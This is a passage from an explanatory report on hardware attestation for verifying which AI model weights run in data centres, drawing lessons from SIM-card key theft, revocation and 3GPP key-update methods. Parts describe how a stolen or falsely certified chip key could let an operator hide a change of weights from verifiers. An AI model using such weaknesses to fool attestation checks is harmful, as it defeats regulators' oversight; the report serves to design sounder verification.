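| Revoking bad keys | The chip's maker | Leave a stolen key valid, or cut off an honest machine |

For a GPU, NVIDIA does most of these jobs itself. A verifier who suspects NVIDIA has nobody else to ask.

The evaluator whose published report has gone out of date might reasonably accept this, because it suspects the developer, and NVIDIA would risk its reputation with every other customer by certifying false keys for one. A regulator in the same country as the chip maker is in an even better position because it can demand documents and impose fines. The developer also doesn't need to supply the expected digest of the weights, since the evaluator can easily record it during the test.

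A rival state would have more trouble. Suppose a Chinese regulator wants to check an American data centre full of American chips. The chip maker is subject to American law, and the American government might secretly order it to sign a false certificate. An American regulator would have the same worry about Chinese chips in China. The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose for international agreements would have this problem unless both sides were satisfied with how the makers build chips and certify keys.

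Publishing the design, as the FlexHEG papers suggest for the guarantee processor, would help with part of this, because both states could look for weaknesses in it. They would still need to check that the factory had followed the design, perhaps by taking finished chips apart, and that nobody had copied the keys on the production line. Proof of Cloud already divides one job among several organisations, which vote on whether to vouch for a machine. But they vouch only for where the machine is, so they still depend on the chip maker's certificates.

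### Finding out that a key has leaked

Revocation depends on somebody reporting the theft, but a company that finds signs of a break-in may keep quiet, as SK Telecom did about the abnormal restart in 2022. After the 2025 breach, the company also violated a government order to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025).

SK Telecom's rivals also made the PIPC's investigations harder. KT learned in March 2024 that some of its servers had malware, did not report it, and later deleted logs from ten servers. LG Uplus, which had encrypted its customers' keys long before SK Telecom's breach, reinstalled or scrapped servers before the PIPC could examine them. The PIPC now wants criminal penalties for destroying evidence before an investigation begins, and rewards for people who report it.

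A chip maker would have similar reasons to hide the loss of its signing key. Admitting the loss could make customers doubt every chip certified with it.

The verifier may notice some key thefts without being told. 3GPP notes that a home operator can look for signs of a cloned card, such as one subscription in use at two distant places. A thief who only uses the stolen key to listen in is much harder to detect. With attestation, the verifier might detect a stolen key if one chip seems to be in two data centres at once or signs for more work than it could do. A data-centre operator who used the key only for the machine it came from, to hide a change of weights, would leave neither clue.

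Revocation is simpler for a home operator than for a chip maker. The home operator controls the only database that matters, so it can stop accepting an old K at once. Verifiers anywhere in the world may be relying on a chip's certificate, and each has to find out that it has been revoked. A verifier who doesn't check for revocations, or who has saved an earlier result, may go on accepting it.

Revoking a stolen key also casts doubt on records signed before the theft. Suppose someone steals a chip maker's key in April, the chip maker revokes it in June, and a customer has a record apparently signed with it in March. The record may be genuine, but a thief can put any date in a forged record, so the customer needs independent evidence that the record existed in March, such as an entry in a public log. The customer also needs to know when the theft happened, which can be hard to establish when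 logs are missing, as they were at SK Telecom.

Rejecting one chip's certificate inconveniences one operator, but if the maker's signing key leaks, verifiers may have to reject every chip certified with it. Honest operators then couldn't prove which weights they are running until the maker issued new certificates. A regulator might hesitate to shut down an industry's attestation because of an unconfirmed theft.

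### Changing K without changing the card

When 3GPP studied how to replace long-term keys, it had no standard way to change K in a card already in use. A home operator that feared a leak had to replace the card or, for an eSIM, the whole profile. Replacing a card inside an electricity meter or a remote sensor can be very expensive. An eSIM's owner has to agree to the new profile and may lose contacts and messages stored in the old one.

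3GPP chose two methods to describe in detail in *Study on detailed Long Term Key Update Process (LTKUP) detailed solutions* (2024), published by ETSI, the European standards body that issues 3GPP's documents.

In one method, the card and the home operator agree on a new K by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret while others listen. Suppose both start with the numbers 5 and 23, which can be public. The card secretly picks 7, divides 5^7 by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The home operator secretly picks 3, divides 5^3 by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The card then divides 10^7 by 23, the home operator divides 17^3 by 23, and both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who hears 17 and 10 could easily work out the 14 with numbers this small, but this should be impractical with numbers of realistic size.

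The two sides then combine this result with the old key:

new K = KDF(result of the exchange, old K)

KDF stands for "key derivation function", a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. An attacker would need both the old K and the result of the exchange, so it would not be enough to steal the old K and listen in, or to break the exchange later, perhaps with a quantum computer. A thief who had the old K could still sit between the two sides and exchange numbers with each of them. ETSI points out that, with a well-designed protocol, the thief would have to stay in the middle more or less forever. Doing that to 23 million customers at once would be very hard.

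The other method uses spare keys:

1. The card maker puts several keys in each card and gives the home operator only one of them.
2. When the home operator wants to change K, it asks the card maker for a spare and its index number.
3. The home operator sends the index to the card in a protected message. The card stores the index but continues to use the old key.
4. The home operator prepares a challenge with the new key. The card checks it with the old key and finds that MAC is wrong.
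5. The card tries the spare key. If MAC is now correct, it switches to that key.

The card maker holds the spare keys, so an intruder who copied the home operator's database would not get them, but an intruder at the card maker could get them all. With either method, the home operator can change keys without waiting for evidence of a theft.

Both methods require new software in the cards and changes to the home operator's servers, so a home operator has to plan for them before a breach. 3GPP decided no binding specification was necessary and left the methods as descriptions. It approved the detailed version in mid-2020, but almost five years later SK Telecom's main remedy was still to hand out new cards.

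### Keys fixed in silicon

Restarting an NVIDIA H100 replaces its attestation key, but if the old key had been stolen, verifiers would still have to reject it. The identity key that certifies the attestation key is built into the chip. If the identity key leaked, the owner would have to replace the GPU or do without its attestations.

A separate security module, like a SIM card, would be cheaper to replace than the AI chip beside it. Loading new keys into existing chips would be cheaper still, but somebody would need the power to load them. A thief or hostile government that gained this power could install its own key, so the verifier would also have to trust whoever holds it.

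A new key is not enough when the weakness is in the mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses have always existed. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and had already been reported to the US government. They did not publish their methods.

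According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. They argue that other laboratories could make similar discoveries.

The statement doesn't name an algorithm, so we can't conclude from it that any particular chip's signatures are weak. But it is a reason to make both keys and the algorithms that use them replaceable. If a chip has a permanent identity key for a signature algorithm that has been broken, it would need a new kind of key, which it could use only if its designers had allowed for that. Standards bodies call the ability to switch algorithms "cryptographic agility", and 3GPP's *TR 33.703* (2026), a draft study on post-quantum cryptography for mobile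 networks, has a section on it.
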